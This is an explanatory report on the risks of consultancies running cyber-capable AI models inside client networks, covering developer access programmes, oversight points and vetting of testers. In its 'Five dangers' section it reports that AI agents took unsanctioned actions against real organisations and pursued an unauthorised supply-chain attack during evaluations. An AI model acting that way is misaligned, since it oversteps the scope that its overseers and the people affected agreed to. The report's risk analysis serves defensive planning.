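# Risks of dual-use AI cyber models run by consultancies inside client networks

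## How consultancies came to run cyber-capable models for clients

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into an organisation's computer systems to find their weaknesses. Organisations usually hire an outside firm for it, partly for the firm's skill and partly because people who built a system tend to overlook its faults. Since 2026, some of these firms have used cyber-capable models in their tests. These are AI models that can find, and often exploit, security flaws in real systems with little human help.

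Such an engagement has three main parties. The developer, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, makes the model and controls access to it. The consultancy runs the model. It may be a large advisory firm, a specialist testing company or a managed security provider, which is paid to look after a client's defences. The client owns all or most of the systems being examined. OpenAI and Anthropic offer their most permissive models only to organisations they approve. A client may benefit from such a model through a consultancy without using it directly.

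### What the models do

Much of a tester's work is reading program code, settings and error messages, guessing where a flaw might be, and testing the guess. Cyber-capable models do both the reading and the testing. OpenAI's November 2026 announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model that the company trained to find exploitable flaws, validate them and develop fixes. Validating a flaw means showing that it is real, often by building an exploit (a program or series of commands that takes advantage of the flaw) and running it against the system or a copy. Validation saves the client from investigating false alarms, but building an exploit also leaves a working means of attack on someone's disk.

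An agent is a model connected to tools, so that it can run commands and take many steps towards a goal. The model itself only produces text. Ordinary software passes that text to a command line, a scanner or a code editor and returns the result to the model, which generates the next step. OpenAI's version of this software is Codex, which connects the models to code, tools, tests and human review, according to *Daybreak*, the main page of OpenAI's cyber-defence programme. A model without tools can explain how to break into a file server, but an agent can find the server, try a password, discover that the same password opens the backup system, and carry on from there while the consultant is away.

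Both are dual-use because the same skill can find a flaw for defenders to fix or for attackers to exploit. Suppose a user asks for a test of whether a certain login page lets a visitor run commands on the server, with proof. If the server's owner has hired the user as a tester, this is defence. From anyone else, it is the beginning of a crime. The request, the commands and the resulting exploit are identical in both cases. The difference lies in who owns the server and what the owner has agreed to, and the request can't establish either, since a criminal can also claim to have permission.

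Developers have tried to separate legitimate security requests from malicious ones with filters and by training models to decline suspicious requests, but these safeguards have been too weak in some respects and too strict in others. In June 2026, Anthropic acknowledged in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built safeguards robust enough for a general release of its strongest cyber capabilities. Axios reported in *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) that many defenders met high refusal rates across the leading models. Developers have responded by offering reduced refusals, a setting for approved users in which the model carries out security tasks it would normally decline.

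Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* states that the restricted Mythos 5.2 and the more widely available Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that intervene. On CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7. Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic does not class as a Mythos model, scored 67.6 with its safeguards switched off by the company. A consultancy approved to use Mythos therefore mainly gains permission to do more with the model, rather than a more intelligent model, and a thief who takes over its account gains the same permission.

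### How far a model gets on its own

The most useful public evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model being tested starts with a foothold in the network and works alone, moving from machine to machine to complete a chain of 32 steps. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete the same chain.

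AISI's newest published results on this network are from July 2026, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The study compared Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model, with the leading US models. The US models completed an average of 28.5 of the 32 steps, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 reached step 17, and GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model, reached step 11. In earlier evaluations, four publicly available closed-weight models had completed all the steps, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

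The same study tested whether models could write exploits. According to The Decoder, the leading US models achieved arbitrary code execution, which gives an attacker full control of the target, in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 achieved it in none. For these tests the institutes disabled the US models' system-level safeguards, which The Decoder notes are active in the public versions. The results are therefore more relevant to a consultancy than to an ordinary user, since Axios describes one of OpenAI's access tiers for approved defenders as a general model without its system-level cyber guardrails.

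Such results go out of date within months. Before April 2025 no model could complete the expert-level puzzles in AISI's collection. A year later, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 per cent of them. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones. AISI reported that by May a newer version finished it in six of ten attempts and completed "Cooling Tower", an industrial network that no earlier model had completed, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. Both developers have since replaced these models more than once. In September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level of cybersecurity capability under the company's own risk framework, so the July averages probably understate the capability of the models consultancies can use now.

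In another respect, the test results overstate what the models could do in a real network. The simulated network has no active defenders or defensive tools, a model isn't penalised for setting off alarms, and the builders deliberately included a path through the network. The later steps also take longer and need more specialist knowledge than the early ones, so completing 28.5 of the 32 steps means doing less than 89 per cent of the work. A company with staff monitoring its security is harder to attack. However, the starting point resembles that of many penetration tests, in which the client gives the testers access and may tell its own defenders not to intervene. The two institutes judged even the weaker Kimi K3 capable of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody directs it and gives it initial access. Most large organisations have a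 few such systems, and finding them is one reason to commission a test.

### From software makers to consultancies

In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, its first large restricted programme, and gave roughly 50 organisations access to Mythos Preview, chiefly to scan their own code. These partners used the model directly rather than through a consultancy. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and on that date Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries, including operators of power, water and healthcare services.

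The same announcement included an estimate that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Vetting each of them separately would take a developer years. If the developer vets a consultancy instead, it reaches all of that consultancy's clients at once, but a single careless or compromised consultancy then exposes all of those clients.

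OpenAI turned to intermediaries on 22 June. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026) reported a new partner programme alongside the full release of a specialised cyber model. It also reported OpenAI's view that models now found flaws faster than defenders could fix them. If that is right, firms with staff to spare for repairs have an advantage. ITPro explained that participants could use a version of GPT-5.5 for trusted users in the security products and services they provide.

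OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) announced an expansion of the programme on 10 August. It named as partners the consultancies Accenture, Capgemini, Cognizant, EY, IBM, KPMG and PwC, the testing specialists NCC Group and SpecterOps, and technology companies such as Cisco and CrowdStrike. Their services included penetration testing, incident response and red teaming, a simulated attack that also tests how well the defenders react. OpenAI argued that clients could benefit from the models without building and running their own specialised AI programme. Only the partner has access to the model.

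Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would go into the products and services of the company's security partners. It described direct access as the riskiest form of use, because a malicious user can try to steer the model towards harm. Someone who uses a product that runs the model in the background and returns only a patch or an alert cannot ask for an exploit. This protects against misuse by the client's staff and the product's customers more than misuse by the people who build and operate the service.

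Access to a rented, remotely hosted model can also be withdrawn, as had already happened with Mythos 5. After its release, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all access to it, and Anthropic later restored access for a set of US organisations with the government's approval. If such an order arrives halfway through a client's test, the consultancy has to finish by other means.

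OpenAI meanwhile renamed its partner programme the "Daybreak Defense Network". On 3 September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported that the network had more than 35 products and partner-operated services combined, and that Daybreak as a whole had 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces. The partnership terms hardly changed. The earlier page, OpenAI's *Daybreak Cyber partner program*, and its successor, OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network*, describe the same two options in the same words. Partners may build the model into a product, or they may use it in managed and advisory services, in which their own trained staff remain "hands-on-keyboard" and customers receive the outcome.

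TrustedSec, a well-known security firm whose main business is breaking into clients' systems with their permission, announced on 8 October that it had joined the network. It planned to use OpenAI's models in penetration tests, red teaming and reviews of cloud systems, with the client's authorisation and with consultants checking the models' findings. TrustedSec will evaluate individual workflows before it widens their use, which is sensible, but it means the firm was still finding out in October where the models help.

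### The path of a request

A hypothetical insurer has 4,000 machines. It runs 2,600 itself, rents 900 in a public cloud and has suppliers run the other 500. It hires a consultancy for a 42-day penetration test by 12 consultants, who bring a cyber-capable model. The insurer has about 200 times as many machines as AISI's simulated network, and another company has some control over 1,400 of them, more than a third.

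One of the consultants in the illustration wants to know whether an old file-transfer server, full of scanned insurance claims, is open to attack. The consultant types an instruction into the agent software, which runs on a test machine inside the insurer's network. The software adds the rules of the engagement, a list of the available tools and the results so far, then sends everything over an encrypted connection to the model, which runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud provider. The service checks the account, automatic filters may screen the request, and the model generates a reply, which might be a command to check the file-transfer server's software version.

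The model can only return text, so at this point nothing has happened to the server. The agent software either runs the command at once or holds it until the consultant approves. When the command runs, it crosses the insurer's network to the server, and the agent software sends the server's response back to the model in the next request. This loop may repeat hundreds of times before the consultant has a finding, which is a reported security flaw with evidence that it is real.

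| Step | Who can see it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The consultant instructs the agent software | The consultancy; the client only if it has access to the logs | The consultancy |
| The software sends the request to the model | The consultancy and the company hosting the model; the client sees that traffic is leaving and where it goes, but normally not what it contains | The client, by closing the connection; the consultancy; the host, by rejecting the account or the request |
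| The model generates a reply | The host, and the consultancy once the reply arrives | The developer, through the model's own refusals and the filters around it |
| The software runs the command | The consultancy; the client, through network monitoring and the target's own records | The consultancy, by withholding approval or shutting the software down; the client, by cutting off the test machine |
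| The result returns to the model | The consultancy and the host | The consultancy, by removing sensitive material first; the client, by closing the connection |
| The consultancy reports the finding | The consultancy and the client | The consultancy, if its review shows the finding to be false |

The developer and the cloud provider can be separate companies, in which case their contract determines which of them may read the text. Neither can tell from a request who owns the target server. The insurer in the illustration knows what it owns, but it sees network traffic that looks like an attack and technically is one. Only the consultancy sees both the instructions and their effects, so it is the best placed of the parties to notice a mistake or to hide one.

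The parties also differ in how quickly they can stop the work. A developer can refuse the next request or close the account, but it cannot recall a command that the agent software already holds. In an emergency, the insurer's surest measure is to disconnect the test machine, which it can do on its own, but anything the agent has already started on other machines will keep running. OpenAI lists identity verification, defined testing scopes, logging, monitoring and human oversight as safeguards for partners' engagements, but says they can apply "depending on the work", so a client that wants all of them has to ask for them.

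### Five dangers

Things can go wrong on this path in five ways, and they call for different precautions.

1. Insiders may misuse the model. One of the 12 consultants in the illustration could turn it on a machine that has nothing to do with the job, or keep a working exploit to sell. Anthropic's warning about direct access applies to them with full force, since direct access is what they need for their work.

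2. Outsiders may steal the access. Whoever takes over a consultant's account gets a model with reduced refusals, and whoever takes over the test machine gets a position inside the insurer's network as well. The danger is more than theoretical, as the unauthorised use of Mythos Preview in April 2026 made plain.

3. Agents may leave the scope, the written list of systems, methods and times that an engagement permits, without anyone wishing it. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents in one of its routine cyber evaluations had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In October it published an examination of why Mythos 5 had pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, one that reaches its target through the software or suppliers the target relies on. In simulations AISI also found that GPT-6 Astra engaged in such activity more often than earlier OpenAI models.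 None of this yields a rate for commercial engagements, and OpenAI has trained GPT-6 Cyber to keep within the limits that researchers set. Still, the first case happened to a government institute that tests agents for a living. In the illustration, the 500 machines that suppliers run are the natural place for an agent to stray.

4. Client data or findings may leak. The agent software sends the output of its commands to the model, so a command that opens a scanned claim can carry a policyholder's medical history to another company's servers. The findings are sensitive in their own right: until the insurer has repaired the flaws, a list of them with evidence is a set of directions for a burglar.

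5. The test may damage live systems. Human testers crash servers too, but an agent issues commands faster than a person can follow them, and it may not know that the fragile old machine it is probing pays out claims. AISI's simulated networks shed little light on this, because no business stops when one of their machines does.

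## Choosing who may operate the model

Before an engagement begins, the client has to decide who can prompt the model. Anyone with that access can ask a cyber-capable model for something nobody planned, so this choice is the first limit on what an insider or a thief could get from it.

Clients can choose from four arrangements. Under output-only access, a user receives a fixed product, such as a patch or an alert, and cannot prompt the model. Under partner-operated access, the consultancy's staff use the model and the client receives the results. Under direct access, the client's own staff use the model through an account with the developer. A client can also run an open-weight model on its own machines. Anyone can download the weights of such a model, which are the numbers it learned in training.

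| Arrangement | Who can prompt the model | What an abuser could obtain | What the client can check | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output-only access | Nobody at the client; the maker of the product fixes the instructions | Findings and patches for whatever code or systems the client has connected | The findings, against its own code; not the steps behind them | Scanning source code, sorting alerts |
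| Partner-operated access | The consultancy's staff | Working exploits, and anything else the consultancy's approval allows | The report, the evidence for each finding and its own network records | Penetration tests, red teaming |
| Direct access | The client's approved staff | The same as from a consultancy's account, for as long as the client keeps its own | Every prompt and reply | The work of a permanent in-house testing team |
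| Open-weight model | Anyone who controls the machine | The stored prompts and findings; the model itself is public anyway | Everything, including the model's version and settings | Simpler work on data that must not leave the building |

A client with direct access to the model gets the fullest records but must also guard the accounts. An organisation without its own testers gains little from direct access. Under the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the help page for the company's vetted access, an organisation that relies on outside testers should let the testing firm apply.

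One advantage of an open-weight model is that nobody can take it away. *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported that the government directive that interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June also led Anthropic to pause Fable 5 for all users. Fable 5 was on general sale, so a client that had chosen it over the restricted model would still have lost service. With an open-weight model, prompts also stay on the client's machines. The drawback is that no developer watches for misuse, and whoever controls the machine can retrain the model to stop refusing requests.

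Open-weight models are also weaker at the work. Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in the July exploit-writing tests. The security blog flyingpenguin (2026) offers weak evidence of a smaller gap. It suggests that an open-weight model costing $0.11 per million tokens (the fragments of words in which models process text) could rediscover the flaw that Anthropic showcased at the launch of Mythos Preview. However, a flaw is easier to find once everyone knows that it exists, and finding one flaw in one program doesn't show that a model can break into a network of thousands of machines.

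### What the developers allow

OpenAI's two routes for partners correspond to two of these arrangements. Managed and advisory services are partner-operated access. Products are effectively output-only access, because a partner must confine the model to what OpenAI calls "bounded product workflows and curated outputs". OpenAI does not let access pass to the customer on either route, so the insurer in the illustration could not take over the consultancy's account on the last day of the test. It also could not borrow the account a month later to check whether a repair had worked, and would have to pay the consultancy to come back.

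Partners in OpenAI's Daybreak programme work at one of two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers defensive tasks such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. Daybreak Red covers penetration testing, red teaming and building exploits, and OpenAI approves organisations for it separately. According to OpenAI, Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some older models, while newer general models such as GPT-6.2 Astra keep their standard safeguards. Red also reduces refusals on the newer models and adds the specialised GPT-5.6 Cyber. GPT-6 Cyber requires further approval beyond Red. A consultancy can therefore be a Daybreak partner and still bring a model that refuses much of the work in a penetration test. The client should ask which tier and model OpenAI has approved the firm to use, as well as whether it belongs to the programme.

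Ordinary Daybreak access, which an organisation can request without becoming a partner, is for internal use only. OpenAI forbids users to resell it, embed it in a product or extend it to outside customers, and it refers anyone who wants to serve customers to the partner programme. The same rules let a user test somebody else's systems with explicit authorisation. It would be risky for a consultancy to argue from this that a client's signature is enough, because the signature only authorises the test. The consultancy still needs OpenAI's approval to offer the model's work to customers. A firm that uses ordinary access for paid client work gives OpenAI a reason to cut off that access, possibly in the middle of a test.

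OpenAI's public page for prospective partners contains no contract text, prices or audit terms. It does not specify what records a partner must keep, whether OpenAI inspects them, or what happens to a running engagement if the partner loses its approval. A client can ask the consultancy for the relevant clauses of its agreement with OpenAI. If they are confidential, the consultancy can still take on the same obligations in its contract with the client.

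Anthropic makes a similar distinction and has published more detail. Its Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Defense Access is for defensive work, Red Team Access is for penetration testers, and Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids and interbank payment networks. By default, each tier covers only internal work. A consultancy needs separate approval for each service it offers clients, and Anthropic can remove it from the programme for unapproved client work.

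The approval comes in two forms. In a managed service, the consultancy's staff run the model and the customer receives only finished work that they have reviewed. In a "constrained product", customers use something built on the model but cannot direct it. Customers may not see the model's raw output in either case. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let customers write prompts. Applicants must also accept a Cyber Defender Partner Addendum, but the help page does not include its text.

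Read strictly, the rule on raw output would require the consultancy to withhold an agent's transcript from the client, even though the transcript is the best record of what the agent did inside the network. Before signing, the client should find out whether it will at least receive the commands the agent ran, with timestamps.

### Giving out results instead of access

The rule follows from Anthropic's argument that direct access is the riskiest form of use. A malicious user cannot steer a product that takes no instructions.

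Anthropic applies the idea in Claude Security, which gives customers a Mythos model's findings without its permissiveness. An Enterprise customer creates a project and connects up to eight repositories, where programmers keep code and its history. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Security*, a Mythos model reads the code, writes a threat model (an account of who might attack the software and how) and reports flaws after critically reviewing its own findings. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Security*, adds that customers don't need approval under the Cyber Verification Program. When a programmer opens a finding to repair it, the work moves to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which uses the models already available in the customer's account.

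In August, Anthropic announced both the Mythos scans and products from other companies, but TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) noted that only the scans were live. In October, an earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* still listed products as "not open yet". Anthropic has since begun to accept applications for constrained products that do defensive work. A client offered a product built on Mythos should ask whether Anthropic has approved it.

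The argument is convincing about the range of possible harm. A dishonest programmer at the insurer could use Claude Security to learn about flaws in the insurer's own code, but could not point Mythos at a bank's network. Part of this protection, however, depends on customers obeying Anthropic's requirement that they scan only code they own. The instructions for connecting a repository outside GitHub require only its address and a token that can read it, and someone who had copied another company's code could supply both.

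The argument is weaker for the code that a scan covers, because a good finding already contains much of what an attack requires. A finding in Claude Security lists the file and lines at fault and includes a field titled "How the attack works". If the flaw is an SQL injection, which lets an attacker insert database commands through an input such as a search box, a competent reader needs little more than that field to exploit it.

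For flaws that are harder to exploit, the reader can give the description to another model. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a research survey, treats building exploits from descriptions of flaws as an established use of agents. *AXE* (2026), a paper on confirming whether reported flaws are exploitable, discusses several systems that start from entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Handing over only the patch would not remove the problem, because a patch shows where the flaw was. *Patch-to-PoC* (2026) studies agents that reproduce known flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers.

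How much protection output-only access still gives depends on how hard it is to turn a flaw into a usable attack. Anthropic points out that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it. Getting from one to the other used to require rare skill. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* describes a test in which Mythos Preview had five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine. It produced a working exploit in 181 of the 250 trials. Anthropic's previous flagship produced two, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity*. Output-only access therefore protects best while recipients of the findings have no such model of their own, and it will protect less as open-weight models catch up.

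Anthropic could remove the detail from the findings, but then they would be hard to check and the flaws hard to fix. A flaw's severity depends on where the software runs and what an attacker needs beforehand, and the source code often doesn't show either. Help Net Security reported that in one set of 27 findings, 14 had the wrong severity rating, and 13 of those were too high. An engineer can correct such a rating only if the finding explains how the attack would work, and can hardly fix an upload page without knowing which upload breaks it.

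It is better to keep the detail and limit who reads it. Claude Security lets a customer share each project with chosen colleagues. The settings need care because, in projects that Anthropic moved to the service's new version in November, a member with permission to view all projects can read findings for code they cannot open on GitHub.

### What consultancies do and what they plan

Consultancies tend to discuss restricted models, ordinary models, research and client work in the same announcement, so a client has to read closely to learn which model a firm runs on whose systems.

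TrustedSec announced in October that it plans to use Daybreak Blue for defensive analysis and Daybreak Red for adversarial testing, in each case "where approved", so the announcement does not establish that the firm already had Red. One planned use is to work out how several small weaknesses might combine into a route to a critical system, which consultants would then compare with the client's real defences. Another is purple teaming, an exercise in which attackers and defenders work together, where the models would help to analyse the records and identify attacks that the client's monitoring missed.

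*NCC Group joins OpenAI Daybreak cyber partner programme* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that NCC Group had access to a version of GPT-5.5 and that its first task was to assess the model internally on security testing data, before any deployment for customers. OpenAI listed the firm among its service partners seven weeks later, but the listing does not show that NCC has run the model for a client.

PwC is also on OpenAI's list, but the service its Singapore firm describes in *Cybersecurity in the age of frontier AI* runs on Claude Opus 4.7, which was generally available. The page discusses Mythos at length as a reason for concern, so a hurried reader could wrongly conclude that PwC was offering it. The service is defensive. It selects and applies protective measures through the client's existing security tools and tests patches before the client installs them.

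The best-documented work on customers' systems also used a generally available model. Anthropic's *How our partners are putting Opus to work for cybersecurity* (2026) reported in May that Wiz, a cloud security company, was using Opus to test more than 150,000 of its customers' assets every week, with thousands of serious findings and "zero false positives". Other figures in the same announcement came from partners' internal work. Palo Alto Networks completed a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks in internal tests, and Accenture raised its security testing coverage from about 10 per cent to over 80 per cent across 1,600 of its own applications. These are the partners' own numbers, and a client should ask how Wiz counted false positives, because having none among thousands of findings a week is a remarkably good result.

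None of these accounts describes a finished client test with a restricted model. The results with Opus are somewhat reassuring for clients, since they show that much useful work doesn't need special permission. A client should also ask the consultancy which tasks in the client's test do need it, because those tasks are the only reason to accept the extra risk.

### Who gets left out

When the strongest models go only to approved organisations, the developers help to decide which security firms prosper. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. A small hospital lacks the staff and contacts that a large firm can use to lobby, although criminals attack hospitals too. Axios also observed that selective access benefits the developers financially, since they can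 charge for a capability while keeping it from the general public. Outsiders could not easily judge whether the restriction was justified. Schneier on Security complained that Anthropic had published its most spectacular successes but little else that would help them do so.

Anthropic's defence is that it wanted to give the organisations behind the world's most critical software time to repair it before attackers obtained similar models. Small organisations benefit from those repairs when they update a browser or an operating system, but the updates don't fix reused passwords, careless settings or an old program written by a former employee. Small organisations will face the same attackers when the head start is over.

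The policy paper *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) proposes three approaches to access, called Promote Access, Manage Access and Deny by Default. The choice between them depends on the model's capability and the defender's maturity and importance. Because a more capable model normally calls for a more mature defender, the weakest defenders are the last to get access under this scheme. *Asymmetry by Design* acknowledges that some organisations go without AI tools needlessly, and suggests that developers add organisational and technical controls that let them admit more defenders. Partner-operated and output-only access are both controls of this kind.

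Developers have responded partly with money. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised Daybreak access, training and technical support, with the subsidised access spread over six months. OpenAI says state and local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can apply. Its list does not include ordinary small manufacturers. Anthropic set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help to secure open-source software. TNW pointed out that such credits pay for the model and not for maintainers, so they help projects that already have people to do the work.

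The results of Patch the Planet, OpenAI's scheme for open-source software, support this, even though the scheme supplies expert reviewers along with the models. Across 65 projects, it has produced 1,885 findings and 661 patches, of which maintainers have accepted 458. That is about one accepted patch for every four findings, though some findings may prove to be false or duplicates.

The developers have also loosened their own restrictions. In May, Anthropic reversed an earlier position and allowed Mythos users to share threat information with others who might have the same weaknesses, according to Reuters' *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity findings with others* (2026). In June, Anthropic said it intended to extend Mythos-class capabilities to many more organisations, and in October it opened the three tiers, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Independent researchers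 and volunteer maintainers can now apply for Defense Access, which includes Mythos models, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. OpenAI accepts individuals for Daybreak Blue.

The objection was stronger in June than it is now. It still applies to offensive testing, for which both developers accept applications only from organisations. Anthropic admits that high demand is pushing its reviews beyond the two-week target. A small company that wants a test using a model with reduced refusals has to hire an approved firm at that firm's price.

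### The insurer's choice

The insurer in the illustration chooses partner-operated access for its 42-day test because it wants to know whether an intruder could move from machine to machine to reach the scanned claims. A service that reads source code cannot show this. Claude Security's terms also exclude most third-party code, which rules out much of the software an insurer runs, probably including the old file-transfer server.

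Direct access to the model would give the insurer fuller records. But the insurer has no testers to use the account or notice when the model goes wrong, and the account would remain a target for thieves after the consultants left. An open-weight model would keep policyholders' records on the insurer's premises, but it might miss a route that an attacker with a better model would find.

The insurer requires the consultancy to show in writing, before the first day, that the developer has approved it for this kind of client work. OpenAI's approval consists of partner status and Daybreak Red, and Anthropic's consists of Red Team Access and approval of the managed service. The insurer also allows only the 12 consultants to prompt the model, and requires every finding to contain enough detail for its engineers to repeat it. If the approval is late, the consultancy starts with a generally available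 model and builds any exploits by hand, as its testers did until this year.

The insurer adds Claude Security for the claims-handling programs its own staff wrote, and the service will keep checking new code after the test ends. It does not offer zero data retention, so Anthropic may keep some of what the service reads. The insurer accepts this because source code shouldn't contain anyone's medical history, and it asks its programmers to check that the test files contain no real claims.

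## Vetting the consultancy and controlling its access

The written approval that the insurer in the illustration asks for proves that a developer has examined the consultancy, but it proves little about the 12 people who will use the model. The developer checks the firm and the firm checks its staff, but the client has to check both, because its data and systems are at risk if the others were careless.

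### What the developer checks

OpenAI first vets the business. According to *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an owner of the firm's account applies, and Persona, an identity-checking company, may then ask the firm's contact by email to complete a "Know Your Business" check. Such a check establishes that the company exists and that the applicant is authorized to act for it. OpenAI then reviews the firm's eligibility and suitability, and may ask about its security skills and planned work. A criminal would struggle to impersonate a well-known consultancy under this procedure, but a patient criminal could register a real company.

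OpenAI's rules differ for individuals, enterprises and partners. Individuals can apply only for Daybreak Blue, the defensive tier. They must be adults with a paid plan, a verified identity and at least one physical security key. They must also turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables passwords and emailed or texted sign-in codes. Someone who has lost every key can recover the account with a saved recovery code, but only after 48 hours, which gives the real owner some time to notice a thief.

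OpenAI requires enterprises that want Daybreak Red, the offensive tier, to use single sign-on, which routes every login through the firm's own staff directory. OpenAI does not mention a physical key in its published enterprise rules, so a consultancy with Red may be able to log in by whatever method its directory accepts, even though a lone researcher with the milder tier must own a key. OpenAI says Red involves stronger verification and access controls, so it may privately require more. A client should still require a physical key in its contract with the consultancy.

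OpenAI does not publish its agreement with partners, so the client can treat the enterprise settings as a minimum for a partner too and ask the consultancy to confirm each one in writing.

Developers make mistakes in vetting too. OpenAI has apologised for a technical fault in its verification process that led it to remove access from some individual Daybreak Blue accounts and ask their owners to apply again. The fault affected the lower tier, but it is a reason not to rely on a developer's approval alone.

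### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic launched the current version of its programme on 6 October with Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). It merged Project Glasswing with an older scheme that gave vetted teams reduced safeguards on less capable models, as Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reported. Anthropic now sets these conditions for its three tiers:

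| Condition | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Login | Multi-factor authentication, which must resist phishing from 15 December 2026 | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication | The same, with single sign-on |
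| Staff and equipment | No further controls listed | Background checks, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic | The same, with malware protection on managed devices |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Multi-factor authentication asks for something besides a password. It resists phishing if a fake login page cannot capture anything that a thief could reuse.

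A testing firm that wants Red Team Access must supply one piece of evidence in its own name. This can be an accreditation such as CREST, an industry scheme, or CHECK, the British government's scheme for firms that test public systems. It can also be full membership of FIRST, an international association of incident response teams. The firm can also use evidence from CVE, the public catalogue of known flaws, by showing either authority to assign CVE numbers or a recent credit for finding a flaw.

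The client should ask which of these proofs the consultancy used, because they are far from equal. An accreditation body looks at how a firm works, whereas a CVE credit shows that somebody there found a software flaw. A firm could earn a CVE credit without ever having run a test inside a client's network.

Smaller firms without any of these proofs must meet a longer list of requirements: a business registration at least a year old, public information about their testing services, and two or more testers with offensive security certificates. They must also provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. This evidence is in one respect more useful, because it concerns actual client work.

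Anthropic asks applicants to attest to their own security controls, but its software enforces some of the rules. In the Claude Console, where firms manage access for their own programs, an administrator cannot activate Red Team Access while API keys are on. These keys let a program use the model without a person logging in. The Console cannot verify background checks or the use of company laptops, so the client should ask for evidence of those.

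Anthropic says that when deciding whether to refuse an organisation, it considers whether a government could compel the firm to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. A consultancy with a large defence practice may therefore wait longer for approval or receive less access than a small commercial tester. Anthropic reviews every applicant for Specialized Access together with the US government, and existing Glasswing members move into that tier.

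The consultancy's wait for access can delay a test the client has already booked. Once it has Red Team Access, the consultancy also needs approval for the managed service it sells, and that approval takes about another week. If it uses Mythos through an outside cloud provider, access starts roughly five business days after approval for the programme. A consultancy with no approvals yet should allow a month, or longer while Anthropic's queue is long. Anthropic can also narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies.

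### Checking the people and the firm

The consultancy is responsible for checking its own staff. Anthropic requires background checks for the two higher tiers but does not specify what they must cover, so the client should find out what they include. At a minimum, the consultancy should confirm each person's identity, employment history and, where the law permits, criminal record. It should also verify certificates with the issuing body.

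A client cannot predict from a background check which consultants will later be tempted to misuse their access. A penetration testing certificate also doesn't guarantee that its holder can supervise an agent, which requires being ready to stop it when its next command looks odd. The client can ask each consultant to demonstrate this on a practice system before the test begins.

The client must also establish which company it is hiring, because large consultancies are often networks of separate national firms under one name. Anthropic asks for evidence that matches the name of the organisation it is verifying, and its approval does not carry over to an applicant's other organisations. If the American firm holds the approval and the insurer signs with the British one, the insurer may have hired a firm without approval. Subcontractors may also lack approval, because a firm with Red Team Access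 can add only people on the team named in its application.

Financial firms in the European Union have a legal standard for some of this. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires certain financial firms to commission threat-led penetration tests. These imitate the methods of real attackers against live systems, and firms normally carry them out at least every three years. Article 27 sets five requirements for the testers:

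- They must be highly suitable and reputable.
- They must have the necessary technical and organisational capabilities, with specific expertise in threat intelligence, penetration testing and red teaming.
- An accreditation body in a member state must have certified them, or they must follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework.
- They must provide independent assurance or an audit report showing that they manage the risks of the test soundly. This includes protecting the client's confidential information and providing redress for business risks.
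- They must carry professional indemnity insurance that covers misconduct and negligence.

A financial firm that uses its own staff as testers needs approval from its regulator, which must also verify that the firm has enough dedicated resources and has avoided conflicts of interest. The threat intelligence must still come from outside the firm. These conditions would apply to a bank whose in-house team used its direct access to a cyber-capable model for such a test.

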